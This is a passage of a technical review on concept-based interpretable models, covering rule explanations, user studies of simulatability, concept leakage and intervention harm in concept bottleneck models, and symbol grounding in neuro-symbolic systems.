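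Changing a concept doesn't expose the problem either. The researchers reversed the most relevant concepts one by one and found that the model's confidence dropped quickly. But when a rule's conditions are joined by "and", reversing one of them will lower the model's confidence however the model chose the rule. If someone keeps the rule from the apple photograph and sets "yellow" to 1, the model no longer answers "banana", even though the crate was the real reason for that answer.

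A better check is to fix the rules before looking at new pictures. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues collect the rules the model used in training, round them to yes-or-no form and join them with "or" into one formula for each class. They concede that this formula may not match the model's exact reasoning. The test by Mencar and colleagues could be extended to this design by applying the formula to new pictures and comparing its accuracy with the model's. If the formula were much less accurate, that would show that the choice of rule mattered more than the rules themselves.

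### A rule beside the answer

Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, adapted the relevance and polarity networks to restaurant reviews, with concepts such as "food" and "noise". The final answer comes from the text's features combined with the concept embeddings, not from the rule, which a separate module produces. With the language model BERT, the final answers were right 69.3% of the time and the rule module's answers 65.4%. Yang accepts that the gap means the concepts can't fully explain some answers.

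The rule module's accuracy doesn't show that it uses the concepts properly. Yang also trained a version without the penalty for concept errors. Its concept accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 85.9% for the full model, yet its rule module was right 67.3% of the time, slightly more often than the full model's. The formula helps explain this because it combines relevance and polarity but leaves out the truth degrees. A rule that mentions "food" can therefore give its result without using the score for whether the food was good.

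### Choosing from a fixed list

Later designs limit what the networks can choose. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that learns a set of rules during training and stores them in a memory. For each input, a neural network selects one rule from the memory, and the model evaluates that rule using ordinary logic. People can read all the rules before the model sees a new input, and experts can change them.

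The selector's reasons are still hidden, but its power now has limits that anyone can work out. Suppose the memory for "banana" contains two rules, "yellow and not round" and "yellow and soft":

| Object | Yellow and not round | Yellow and soft | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, not round, soft | yes | yes | banana |
| Yellow, not round, hard | yes | no | depends on the selector |
| Yellow, round, soft | no | yes | depends on the selector |
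| Yellow, round, hard | no | no | not a banana |
| Not yellow | no | no | not a banana |

Whatever the selector does, the model calls an object a banana only if it scores the object as yellow, so it won't call the apple in front of the crate a banana. But for a hard yellow object that isn't round, the answer depends on which rule the selector chooses, and the printed rule doesn't show why it was chosen over the other.

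*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) explains how software can check such guarantees. It adds a statement for each rule meaning "the selector chose this rule", and requires that no two of these statements be true together. With s₁ and s₂ for the two statements, the banana example becomes

banana ⇔ (s₁ and yellow and not round) or (s₂ and yellow and soft)

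A program called a model checker can then determine whether a property holds for every possible choice. The 2025 design also uses rules to predict some concepts from others, so developers can check the relations between concepts as well as the model's answers. In the paper's example, whenever the model predicts "black wings", it must not predict "white wings" or "pigeon". This comes close to the view's original idea, because a developer can prove that two concepts exclude each other in the model as they do for people.

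The guarantees depend on the rules in the memory. If it contained the rules "yellow" and "not yellow" for the same class, the selector could give either answer for any object, and the model would be as unconstrained as the Deep Concept Reasoner, though a reader could see this in the list of rules. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* reports accuracy close to that of networks without concepts. When the concept list is incomplete, a model can achieve this only if its selector uses information beyond the concepts. The paper also lists as limitations that its explanations use only positive reasoning and that nobody had yet checked such a model against safety requirements in a realistic setting.

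A fixed list of rules can also summarise the computation instead of carrying it out. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) builds its rules from patches of medical images of the digestive tract, removes duplicates and reuses the list unchanged on new images. To choose between two classes, the method adds up the contributions from all of each class's prototypes, or typical examples, and compares the totals. The printed rules have to be short enough for people to follow, and in one demonstration each class has a single condition. Such a rule gives the main reason for the answer, but not how much the other prototypes contributed.

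## The view that only readers can show whether the meaning got across

A printed rule that leaves things out may still tell readers enough, and one way to find out is to ask them. The logical test of Mencar and colleagues doesn't involve readers, because it assumes how they reason. Other researchers, who start from the idea that meaning is always conveyed to someone, show people a model's explanation and ask what the model will do next. Someone who has understood "apple, because round (0.9) and small (0.8)" should be able to predict the model's answer for a cherry or a brick.

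Researchers call this simulatability. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that an explanation is useful insofar as it lets people predict how the model will behave on inputs they haven't seen. A single test of this kind covers names, degrees, connectives and dependence, because a fault in any of them will make readers predict wrongly about some object. The test also takes account of who is reading.

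### Liking a rule, applying it and predicting the model

User studies often measure something easier than prediction. Suppose a model prints the rule "if it is round and small, it is an apple", but its score for "round" really measures redness. If researchers ask people whether they like the rule, most will approve, because it is a sensible thing to say about apples. If researchers ask people to apply the rule as written, they will do that well too. The fault appears only when someone compares their answers with the model's:

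| Object | Answer from the printed rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | apple | apple |
| Green apple | apple | not an apple |
| Small red die | not an apple | apple |
| Grey brick | not an apple | not an apple |

A careful reader applies the rule correctly to all four objects but predicts the model's output correctly for only two. Whether readers like a rule and whether they can apply it are both worth measuring, but neither can show whether the names match the model's concepts.

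### Grandparents without the word

The most careful study of how well people apply rules borrows its method from primary school, where children read a passage and then answer questions about it. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, define the comprehensibility of a logic program for a group of people as

C(S, P) = average accuracy of people in group S when they use program P to classify new cases

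after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. (In the experiment itself, the program reappeared alongside the first question.)

The programs described the family relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program called its relation "p", and people had to work out from the rules who stood in relation p to whom. Half of the design used the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and the other half used "q1" and "q2". Some versions also contained an invented predicate, which is a helper relation that a learning program introduces by itself. This one was called "p1" and meant "parent". It reduces the program for "great-grandparent" from eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, to three.

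Schmid and colleagues tested 87 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog, and analysed the results of 78. For each relation p, students answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob, and had to suggest a suitable name for p before or after the questions.

Average scores were higher with familiar words for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather", where the estimated gain was about one and a half questions out of seven. The researchers also had four more specific hypotheses. They expected people who understood a program to answer faster, and this held, with a correlation of −0.38 between time and score. They expected people who could name the relation to score higher, and this held for every relation:

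| Relation | Score with correct name | Score with wrong name | Score with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

The other two hypotheses had less support. One was that the invented predicate would help most where it shortened the program most. It helped with "great-grandparent" only when the other names were meaningless and people named the relation last, and even then the effect was borderline (p = 0.09). The other was that people who took a long time to find a name would get it wrong more often. They did, except with "ancestor", but most of the differences were too small to be sure of.

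Students who are good at logic will probably do well both at naming a relation and at using its rule, so the table doesn't establish that finding the right name helps people to use a rule. Telling students to name the relation first did not generally raise their scores. In the middle column, students who got the name wrong still answered about five questions out of seven correctly on three of the relations. They often gave a name that was too narrow, such as "grandfather" for "grandparent", but could follow the rules anyway.

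A follow-up experiment by largely the same group shows this more clearly. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, had set the standard in 1988 that a learning program should teach people something they can then use, and the researchers designed the experiment to meet it. They disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry and renamed the relation "exothermic". They gave 22 students examples and asked them to find the rule. Only one succeeded, and the others averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After reading the rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. A second group of 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33.

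So the learned rules helped people and met Michie's standard. But the students applied "exothermic" well even though the word has nothing to do with grandparents. A test of this kind shows that people can apply a rule, whatever its terms are called.

### What people find plausible

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish a rule's plausibility, or whether people like it, from its comprehensibility, which they define much as Schmid and colleagues do. They collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people on a crowdsourcing website. In the main experiment, people saw two computer-learned rules, one long and one short, and chose the more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, film ratings and the quality of life in cities. The researchers chose these subjects because most people can follow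 such rules but can't tell whether they are true.

People in this experiment tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and cities, although developers usually assume that people prefer short ones. The rank correlations between length and preference were 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, on a scale where 0 means no relation. For traffic and films, length made no difference. In one example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, the short rule is that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, while the longer rule uses four properties of the gills, stalk and spores. They also cite an older study in which medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short.

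When the researchers added figures on how well each rule about films had worked, people also tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions (a correlation of 0.24), but they ignored how many films the percentage was based on. In one pair, the first rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the second for 53% of only 55. A difference of one percentage point means very little with so few films.

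The people in this study didn't have to predict what a model would do, so their preferences can't show whether a rule describes a model. Preferences may also differ from person to person. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll on how interpretable people found various fuzzy systems, to learn which numerical measure came closest to human opinion. The answers were so diverse that at first they seemed to have nothing in common, but on closer inspection the researchers found several types of user. They concluded that no single measure would be widely accepted, and recommended an index that adapts to the problem and to the user's criteria.

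### Friends and colleagues

People may prefer long rules partly because they misread "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from psychology: "He invited friends and colleagues to the party." People don't take this to mean that every guest was both a friend and a colleague. Someone who reads "round and small" the same way will expect the model to accept anything round or small, including dinner plates and dice.

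To see how common this is, the researchers repeated the experiment with extra questions in the entry quiz. In each of these, one rule contained conditions that can't both be true, so anyone who understood "and" as logicians do should have preferred the other rule. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the cities and from 13% to 44% for the mushrooms. Some of them may have read carelessly rather than misunderstood the word, but these workers had good records on earlier tasks. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules vanished for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

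Readers may also misunderstand a rule because of a well-known error in reasoning about probability. Psychologists described a woman named Linda, who had been a politically active student, and asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In the original study 85% chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. The apple model multiplies its scores, so adding a condition to its rule can only lower the result. A reader who makes the Linda mistake will expect "round and small and shiny" to give a higher result than "round and small".

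This is a problem for the logical view, because a model can treat "and" exactly as logic requires and still mislead a third of its readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that joining whole statements instead of categories, or drawing the rule as a tree, may help.

### Asking people to predict the model

Prediction tests follow a common pattern, which *ConSim* (2025) divides into three phases. The reader first learns what the task is and, in some versions, which concepts matter to the model overall. The reader then studies examples together with the model's answers and explanations. Finally, the reader predicts the model's answers to new cases. The score is the share of correct predictions.

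That share means little without a baseline. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted how models would classify beer reviews and news stories. The researchers chose texts so that every model was right 80% to 90% of the time. Anyone who classified each text correctly would therefore match the model on at least 80% of them without reading an explanation. To account for this, the researchers first had people classify the texts without any explanation. They also collected ratings of how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanations were, which measured people's opinions of the explanations separately from their ability to predict the model.

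Explanations can make people much more confident in their predictions of a model's answers without making those predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with the language model GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanations were ordinary prose, not concept scores. With them, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

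Hong and Roth consider this a modest improvement, though the gain reached six points for some kinds of question. People did best when the explanation named a criterion they could apply to the new question. In other cases a persuasive detail misled them. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. With so few participants the two-point gain is uncertain, but the jump in confidence is clear, and it would have looked like success in a study that collected only ratings.

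### Correcting the model's concepts

Concept bottleneck models offer another way to learn what readers take a name to mean, because people can change a concept they disagree with. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 people in all. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, with one of four levels of help:

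| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, showing people the concepts along with the answer did not produce a statistically significant improvement over showing the answer only. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding those people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% with the answer only. The people who made changes may have been more diligent to begin with, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because excluding the same sort of people made no comparable difference for the emails.

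These percentages measure how well people did the task, not how well they predicted the model. The changes people made to the concepts are more relevant to whether the meaning got across, because someone who switches off "striped chest" is in effect denying that the name applies. On the sparrows, people changed a concept 33% of the time when the model's verdict was wrong and only 5% of the time when it was right. Readers and researchers evidently meant much the same by "striped chest". On the emails, where the concepts were vaguer, such as "operational tone", the figures were 22% and 9%. When two of the researchers labelled the items, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

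Bogani and colleagues also renamed some of the email detectors so that participants would understand them more easily. The detector that people saw as "update notification" was trained on examples labelled "curiosity", and the one for "operational tone" on examples labelled "neutral". The renaming was reasonable, but a name that is easier to understand isn't necessarily a better description of what the detector does. The detector behind "attachment interaction" found only 7% of the test emails that had the corresponding label.

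Even with perfect concept names, people could not have predicted this model reliably, because the screen showed only whether each concept was present, while the model used the strength of each concept's score. The instructions warned that the same set of concepts could lead to different answers.

Readers can also misjudge what follows from a concept even when its name fits. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions and 104 lay people play blackjack, each with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Participants who could change the concept values often made them more accurate, but this mostly did not improve the model's answers, except for a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Only 14 of the experts'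 93 changes altered the model's answer.

Furby and colleagues conclude that the models and the people gave different weight to the same concepts. They may be right, but it is not surprising that most answers stayed the same, since the skin model had 22 concepts and experts changed only two or three in a picture. People also made many of the changes just to see what moving a slider would do. Still, the result is less encouraging than the intervention curves of Koh and colleagues, who took their corrections from a dataset.

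### Swapping the names

Readers differ, which is a problem for all such tests. Schmid and colleagues first tried their material on 16 computer science students in London, and 13 of them answered every question correctly whether the names were familiar or not. The students in their main experiment had less practice with Prolog and did benefit from familiar names. A result therefore holds for a particular group of readers, which is why S appears in the formula for comprehensibility. Researchers can at least measure how far the readers within a group agree. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people described highlighted parts of pictures in a word or two, and the researchers calculated how similar their descriptions of the same concept were. An advantage of this method is that nobody sees the official name beforehand. But people may all agree on "beak" because they can see a beak, while the model responds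 to something else in the same place.

Guessing is a more serious problem, because familiar names make it easy. Poché and colleagues studied this with language models in place of human readers. They chose test cases so that the model under study got half of them right, which meant that a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names, with no explanation or examples, scored above 70%, so it evidently made many of the same mistakes as the model under study.

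The explanations could then add little. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against that answer. Another method's main concept was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The average score was 71.2% for both.

Hiding the names of the classes doesn't solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced "surgeon" with a label like "Class_0", the most successful explanation was one that only linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It revealed the hidden name but nothing about how the model worked. Language models may guess more readily than people do, but a person who knows what surgeons do could also guess from the name.

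A better control is to keep the classes as they are and change the names of the concepts. One group of readers sees the original names, a second sees the same explanations with the names swapped between concepts, and a third sees meaningless symbols like the ones McDermott proposed. Everyone predicts the model's answers for the same objects. Readers in all three groups can guess from the classes equally well, so if the groups are large and chosen at random, a difference between them must come from the names. For example, one model prints "round" but measures redness. Readers who see "round and small" predict two of the four objects in the earlier table correctly, which is no better than just saying what each object is. If "red" and "round" are swapped, readers see "red and small" and get all four right. The swap would reveal the wrong name as long as the test includes green apples and red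 dice.

Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues included such a comparison, and the nearest evidence comes from programmers. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professional developers six pieces of real code, with either the original names or single letters. For three of the six, the original names made no significant difference. The names in those three turned out to be poor or misleading, and Avidan concludes in a thesis on the same work that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can cause errors. The sample was small, but presumably nobody had chosen the names to mislead. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) draws the lesson that a name can look good to the person who chose it and still mislead others.

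## Does extra information in a concept score mislead the people who use it?

A leaky model can give more right answers than its displayed concepts could support, so people who read or correct those concepts see only some of the reasons for its answers. Critics of leakage expect these people to misjudge the model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics seldom define what makes a model less interpretable, which makes their claim untestable, and also reports an experiment applying the field's usual measures to a model with a lot of room to leak.

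### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

The experiment used the bird photographs and the 112 concepts of Koh and colleagues. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour, and Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven groups chosen at random. That left 22 concepts for telling 200 species apart. One model predicted the species from those concepts alone, and its label predictor was trained on their true values. The other model had 500 extra unnamed, unlabelled units in its bottleneck, which could store any information that helped predict the species. Its training included the full-intervention loss, which measures the error when all 22 concepts are set to their true values.

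| Measure | Confined model | Model with 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Species identified correctly | 47.61% | 73.31% |

The model with unnamed units was far more accurate than the confined model, and its concept scores were about as good. It also responded well to corrections. After several, it was more accurate than the confined model with all 22 concepts correct, so it must have been using information from outside the list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related design that exceeded 90% accuracy on an incomplete version of the bird data once every listed concept had its true value. Training for corrections kept that design responsive to them even when its side channel grew from 20 dimensions to 500.

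Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' label predictors to find out whether they used the named concepts in the same way. Both predictors compute a weighted sum for each species, so the five units with the largest weights can be compared. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two confined models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. A model with unnamed units trained without the full-intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the confined model. Picking five of the 522 units at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. The pattern was similar for shorter and longer lists.

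### What the measures leave out

The ROC-AUC depends only on the 22 named scores, so it would be the same whatever the unnamed units contained. It shows that the "black wing" score still separates black wings from others, which is useful to know, but the critics did not doubt that.

The overlap is better evidence. If leakage had changed how the label predictor uses the named concepts, the five largest weights would probably have differed between the models, as they did without the special loss. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, and many small weights can together outweigh them. Suppose five named concepts have a weight of 2 each and all 500 unnamed units have a weight of 0.1. Named scores lie between 0 and 1, so those five concepts can add at most 10 to a species' total. If every unnamed unit has a value of 1, together they add 50. Unnamed units can also take values far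 above 1, so their weights are a poor guide to their influence.

These numbers are invented, but the accuracy figures show that the unnamed units matter. The leaky model's accuracy is nearly 26 percentage points higher, so it was right and the confined model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Since their named scores were about equally good, most of the difference in accuracy must come from information that never appears on the screen.

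Debot and Marra point out that a model's side channel can hold a great deal of information about the answer even when the model relies heavily on its concepts and so responds strongly when someone corrects them.

The leaky model is harder to understand in at least one testable sense. It can give different answers for two photographs with the same 22 scores, whereas the confined model always gives the same answer, so someone who knew the confined model's weights could work out its answer from the scores on the screen. Espinosa Zarlenga could fairly respond that the answers people can predict this way are wrong more than half the time. The leaky model is clearly better for a birdwatcher who wants to know the species, but someone who has to check whether the stated reasons justify a decision may still prefer the confined one.

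### Two errors that cancel

People who correct a model face a different risk. They may supply a true value and get a worse answer. Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm and define it as

harm(S) = average error after correcting the concepts in S − average error before

Here S is any selection of the listed concepts, and the unnamed units keep their original values. A positive result means the corrections did damage. Full harm is the result when S contains every listed concept, and partial harm is the result when it contains only some. Partial harm matters more in practice because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all. A model can do well at the end of its intervention curve and still do badly after the two or three corrections a busy person makes.

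Partial harm can happen without any leakage. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. A model sees a photograph of each switch, decides whether it is up or down, and applies that rule. Someone has mounted both cameras upside down, so the model misreads both switches:

| Stage | Switch A | Switch B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | up | down | on |
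| Model's reading | down | up | on |
| After correcting A | up | up | off |
| After correcting A and B | up | down | on |

The model correctly says that the light is on because its two mistakes cancel out. A person who corrects only the first mistake makes the answer wrong. This happens even though the rule is correct, the two concepts fully determine the answer, and each score is just a yes or no, so it can't carry extra information.

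Correcting A can spoil one answer and still reduce errors on average. It repairs the answer when the model misread only A and spoils it when the model misread both switches, so the average error rises only if the model misreads both more often than it misreads A alone. If it misreads each switch 10% of the time, independently of the other, it misreads A alone 9% of the time and both 1% of the time. Correcting A then cuts wrong answers from 18% to 10%. With the upside-down cameras, correcting A increases wrong answers because the two errors occur together. Blurred or badly lit photographs could have a similar effect in a real model.

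### A unit that makes up for the encoder's mistakes

Unnamed units add another way for corrections to go wrong. In the earlier example with four animals, the list contained "has legs" but not "has scales". Suppose the model has to predict whether an animal is a reptile, and it has one unnamed unit. The unit could record whether the animal has scales. It could also compare the scales with the model's own score for "has legs", and be 1 if exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can recover the scales from the unit and that score. For example, when the unit is 1, the animal has scales if the score is 0 and lacks them if the score is 1.

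Suppose a lizard stands in tall grass, and the encoder fails to detect its legs and gives "has legs" a 0. The lizard has scales, so the unit is 1. From these two values, the predictor infers scales and correctly outputs "reptile". A person then spots the legs and changes the "has legs" score to 1. The unit stays at 1, so the predictor now infers no scales and outputs "not a reptile". The unit's 1 indicated scales only in combination with the encoder's mistaken 0.

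Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage excludes this model. Having legs tells nobody whether one of these four animals is a reptile, but in this model the score for legs is essential to the answer, which violates localisation. Verghese and colleagues get round the exclusion by keeping the same kind of unit and changing the question. In their proof the answer is a number that depends on both properties:

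Y = C + bU

C is 1 if the listed concept is present, U is 1 if the unlisted one is, and b is any number above 1. With legs as C, scales as U and b = 10, the lizard's correct answer is 11. While its legs go unnoticed, the model answers 10, which is off by 1. After the correction it answers 1, which is off by 10. If the encoder misreads legs in a share p of photographs, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from p to b²p, so

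harm = (b² − 1) × p

Localisation now holds exactly, because the true concept and the model's score each contribute one bit about the answer. Sufficiency falls short only by the uncertainty that the encoder's errors introduce, which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Making p smaller brings the conditions closer to holding, but a large enough b can still push the harm above any limit. The two conditions therefore cannot guarantee safe corrections.

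In the theorem, "arbitrary" refers to the size of the errors. The share of wrong answers in this construction is p both before and after the correction, but the errors can grow without limit because b is unbounded. That would be alarming in a model that recommends drug doses, but a species name is either right or wrong, so its error can't grow. When concepts are strictly yes or no, a correction also changes nothing on photographs where the concept was already right, so it can't spoil more answers than there were misread photographs. Experiments are needed to measure how often corrections do harm, and how much.

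### Penalising every step backwards

The full-intervention loss discourages the unit in the lizard example, because the model gets a worse result once someone has supplied the true concept. It can't detect the problem with the switches, where the answer is right again after both corrections. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which looks at one correction at a time:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

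Each training step starts with a random number of concepts treated as already corrected, then corrects one more. If that correction increases the error, the penalty equals the increase; otherwise it is zero. The penalty is used to train the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept encoder, because the model could then reduce the penalty by distorting its concept scores. A sequence of corrections can't raise the average error if none of the individual corrections does.

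They tried this first on artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and fifteen unlisted ones. Five concepts can be corrected in only 120 different orders, so they could check them all. Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. The full-intervention loss made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst harm from these partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

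On the bird photographs they drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts and trained three models on each, all with 32 unnamed units. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error by 0.0198. With the full-intervention loss, it reduced the error by 0.0019. The monotonic loss made its difference along the way:

| Training | Worst partial harm | Orders with a harmful point | Accuracy before corrections |
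|---|---|---|---|
| Full-intervention loss only | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| Both losses | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The 91.2% figure makes the harm sound worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average error at any intermediate point exceeded its starting value by more than 0.00000001. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right species. A rise of 0.0054 means that probability falls by about half a percent of its value, for example from 50% to 49.7%. Nearly all orders increased the error at some point, but by very little when averaged over all the photographs. The changes for individual birds could be much larger, since predictions that improve can offset those that get worse in the average.

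Low harm also doesn't prove that corrections are useful. A label predictor that ignored the named concepts would show no harm at any point, because correcting them would change nothing. The models trained with the full-intervention loss seem to have benefited little from corrections, since correcting all 50 concepts produced a gain of only 0.0019.

This contrasts with the large gains in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, and two differences in set-up could explain why. Espinosa Zarlenga gave every bird its species' majority labels, so each "true" value was also a clue to the species. Verghese and colleagues used the labels for individual photographs, which are noisier. Espinosa Zarlenga also corrected all the concepts in a group together. If a model mistakes a white wing for a black one, this sets "white" to 1 and "black" to 0. Verghese and colleagues corrected single concepts in random order,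 which can leave a wing marked as both entirely white and entirely black, a combination that probably did not appear in the label predictor's training data. They acknowledge that some of their half-corrected states are implausible. A real user would probably fix both colours at once.

In both of Verghese and colleagues' experiments, the less the listed concepts explained about the answer, the more harm full correction did and the more orders of correction were harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary when the list is incomplete, so the models that most need extra information are also the ones in which corrections are least reliable. His own further tests include an example, using animal photographs with only nine of 85 concepts listed. Some models that gave each concept a single score started out more accurate than the confined model, although they could store extra information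 only in those scores. Their accuracy then dropped as corrections overwrote that information. All of these models had been trained with the full-intervention loss.

### Noise that survives correction

All these tests used photographs like those in training. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the photographs change. Its example is a radiologist with a noisy x-ray that a person can still read. The model may misjudge the concepts, but the radiologist can supply them, and the model's answer should then be accurate again.

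In a plain bottleneck, accuracy recovers as far as the listed concepts allow once every concept has its true value, because the answer then no longer depends on the photograph. Accuracy on noisy and clean photographs ended up the same.

In concept embedding models, by contrast, correcting a concept swaps one list of numbers for another, but both lists are computed from the photograph, so they carry the effects of any noise along with the useful extra information. Even with every concept corrected, these models were significantly less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. A user could see a wrong answer even though every concept listed was correct.

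Noise also sharply reduced accuracy before any correction. With a quarter of the concept groups listed, a concept embedding model identified the species in bird photographs correctly 74% of the time. That fell to 24% when random black and white dots replaced 5% of the pixels.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's list into a fixed part, which is the same for every photograph, and a part that depends on the photograph. It combines them as

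fixed part + (1 − H) × photograph's part

where H is the uncertainty of the concept score in bits. A score of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.08, so the model keeps 92% of the extra information. A score of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1, so the model keeps none. This works because concept scores tend to become less certain on unfamiliar pictures. Training also removes the photograph's part at random and rewards the model for answering from the fixed parts alone.

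Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a sensible minimum standard that once a person has supplied some true concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as a predictor that knows only those concepts. On noisy pictures, MixCEM was the only leaky design that usually met this standard. It failed on a set of pictures with automatically generated concept labels, and briefly on celebrity faces. On the animal photographs with few listed concepts, it was up to about 48% better than the ordinary concept embedding model, and up to about 41% better than a version trained specifically to take corrections. With 5% noise on the birds, though, it identified only 30% of species before corrections, and it didn't always regain its full accuracy after them. If the noise also hides a concept from the expert, the expert can't correct it.

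In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that changed data may be a serious problem for leaky models but sets it and shortcut learning aside as concerns that aren't specific to models with named concepts. That is reasonable for shortcuts, which any neural network can learn, but less convincing for noise, because the plain bottleneck recovered after corrections and the leaky models did not. Developers who choose leakage for accuracy should therefore test corrections on the kinds of damaged or unusual pictures their users will meet.

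### What people would have to do

None of these experiments involved a person correcting anything. Furby and colleagues came closest to testing this, by letting skin experts and blackjack players change a model's concepts. Seven of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so, but they changed so few per case that almost all their corrections were partial. In the blackjack study, the model's suggestions agreed with the players' moves more often after the changes than before, but making changes did not significantly improve the accuracy of play. Furby and colleagues warn that this can mean people trust the model too much. Their models had no unnamed units, however, so we can't tell from this study whether leakage makes the problem better or worse.

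Settling the question would take a study in which real users make partial corrections on an incomplete list of concepts. Everyone would see the same cases and list. One group would work with a confined model, a second with a leaky model trained on the full-intervention loss, and a third with a leaky model trained on both that loss and the monotonic loss. Every group would have the same limit on corrections, as in the tests of Skirzyński and colleagues. Users would choose their own corrections and, before each one, predict how the answer would change.

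Espinosa Zarlenga's position would have strong support if the people with leaky models ended with more right answers and predicted the effects of their corrections about as well as the others. The critics would have the better case if people with leaky models more often accepted a wrong answer because the concepts above it looked right, or abandoned a right answer after a true correction. The test should include some noisy or unusual cases, because a leaky model that helps people on clean photographs may mislead them on damaged ones.

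## Can correct rules and correct answers settle what the concepts mean?

Correcting a model's concepts makes sense only if the person and the model use the concept names the same way. Labelling every concept in the training data helps ensure this, but labels are expensive, so some developers rely on rules instead. They write the rules and show the model pictures with the right answers, and the model learns what each concept must look like for the rules to give those answers. Systems like this, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, are called neuro-symbolic.

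*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car to show what can go wrong. The car's concept encoder predicts whether a camera picture contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. A fixed rule then makes the car stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and go otherwise. The training pictures are labeled with the right action but not with the concepts. Suppose that after training the car stops whenever it should and at no other time. Its rule and its answers are correct, but its "pedestrian" concept may still not mean pedestrian.

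### Twenty-seven ways to drive correctly

A road can be in one of four concept states: empty, with only a pedestrian, with only a red light, or with both. An encoder may report each state as itself or as one of the others. Here are three encoders that never cause a wrong action:

| On the road | Intended report | Swapped | Everything is a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
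| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | both | both | red light |

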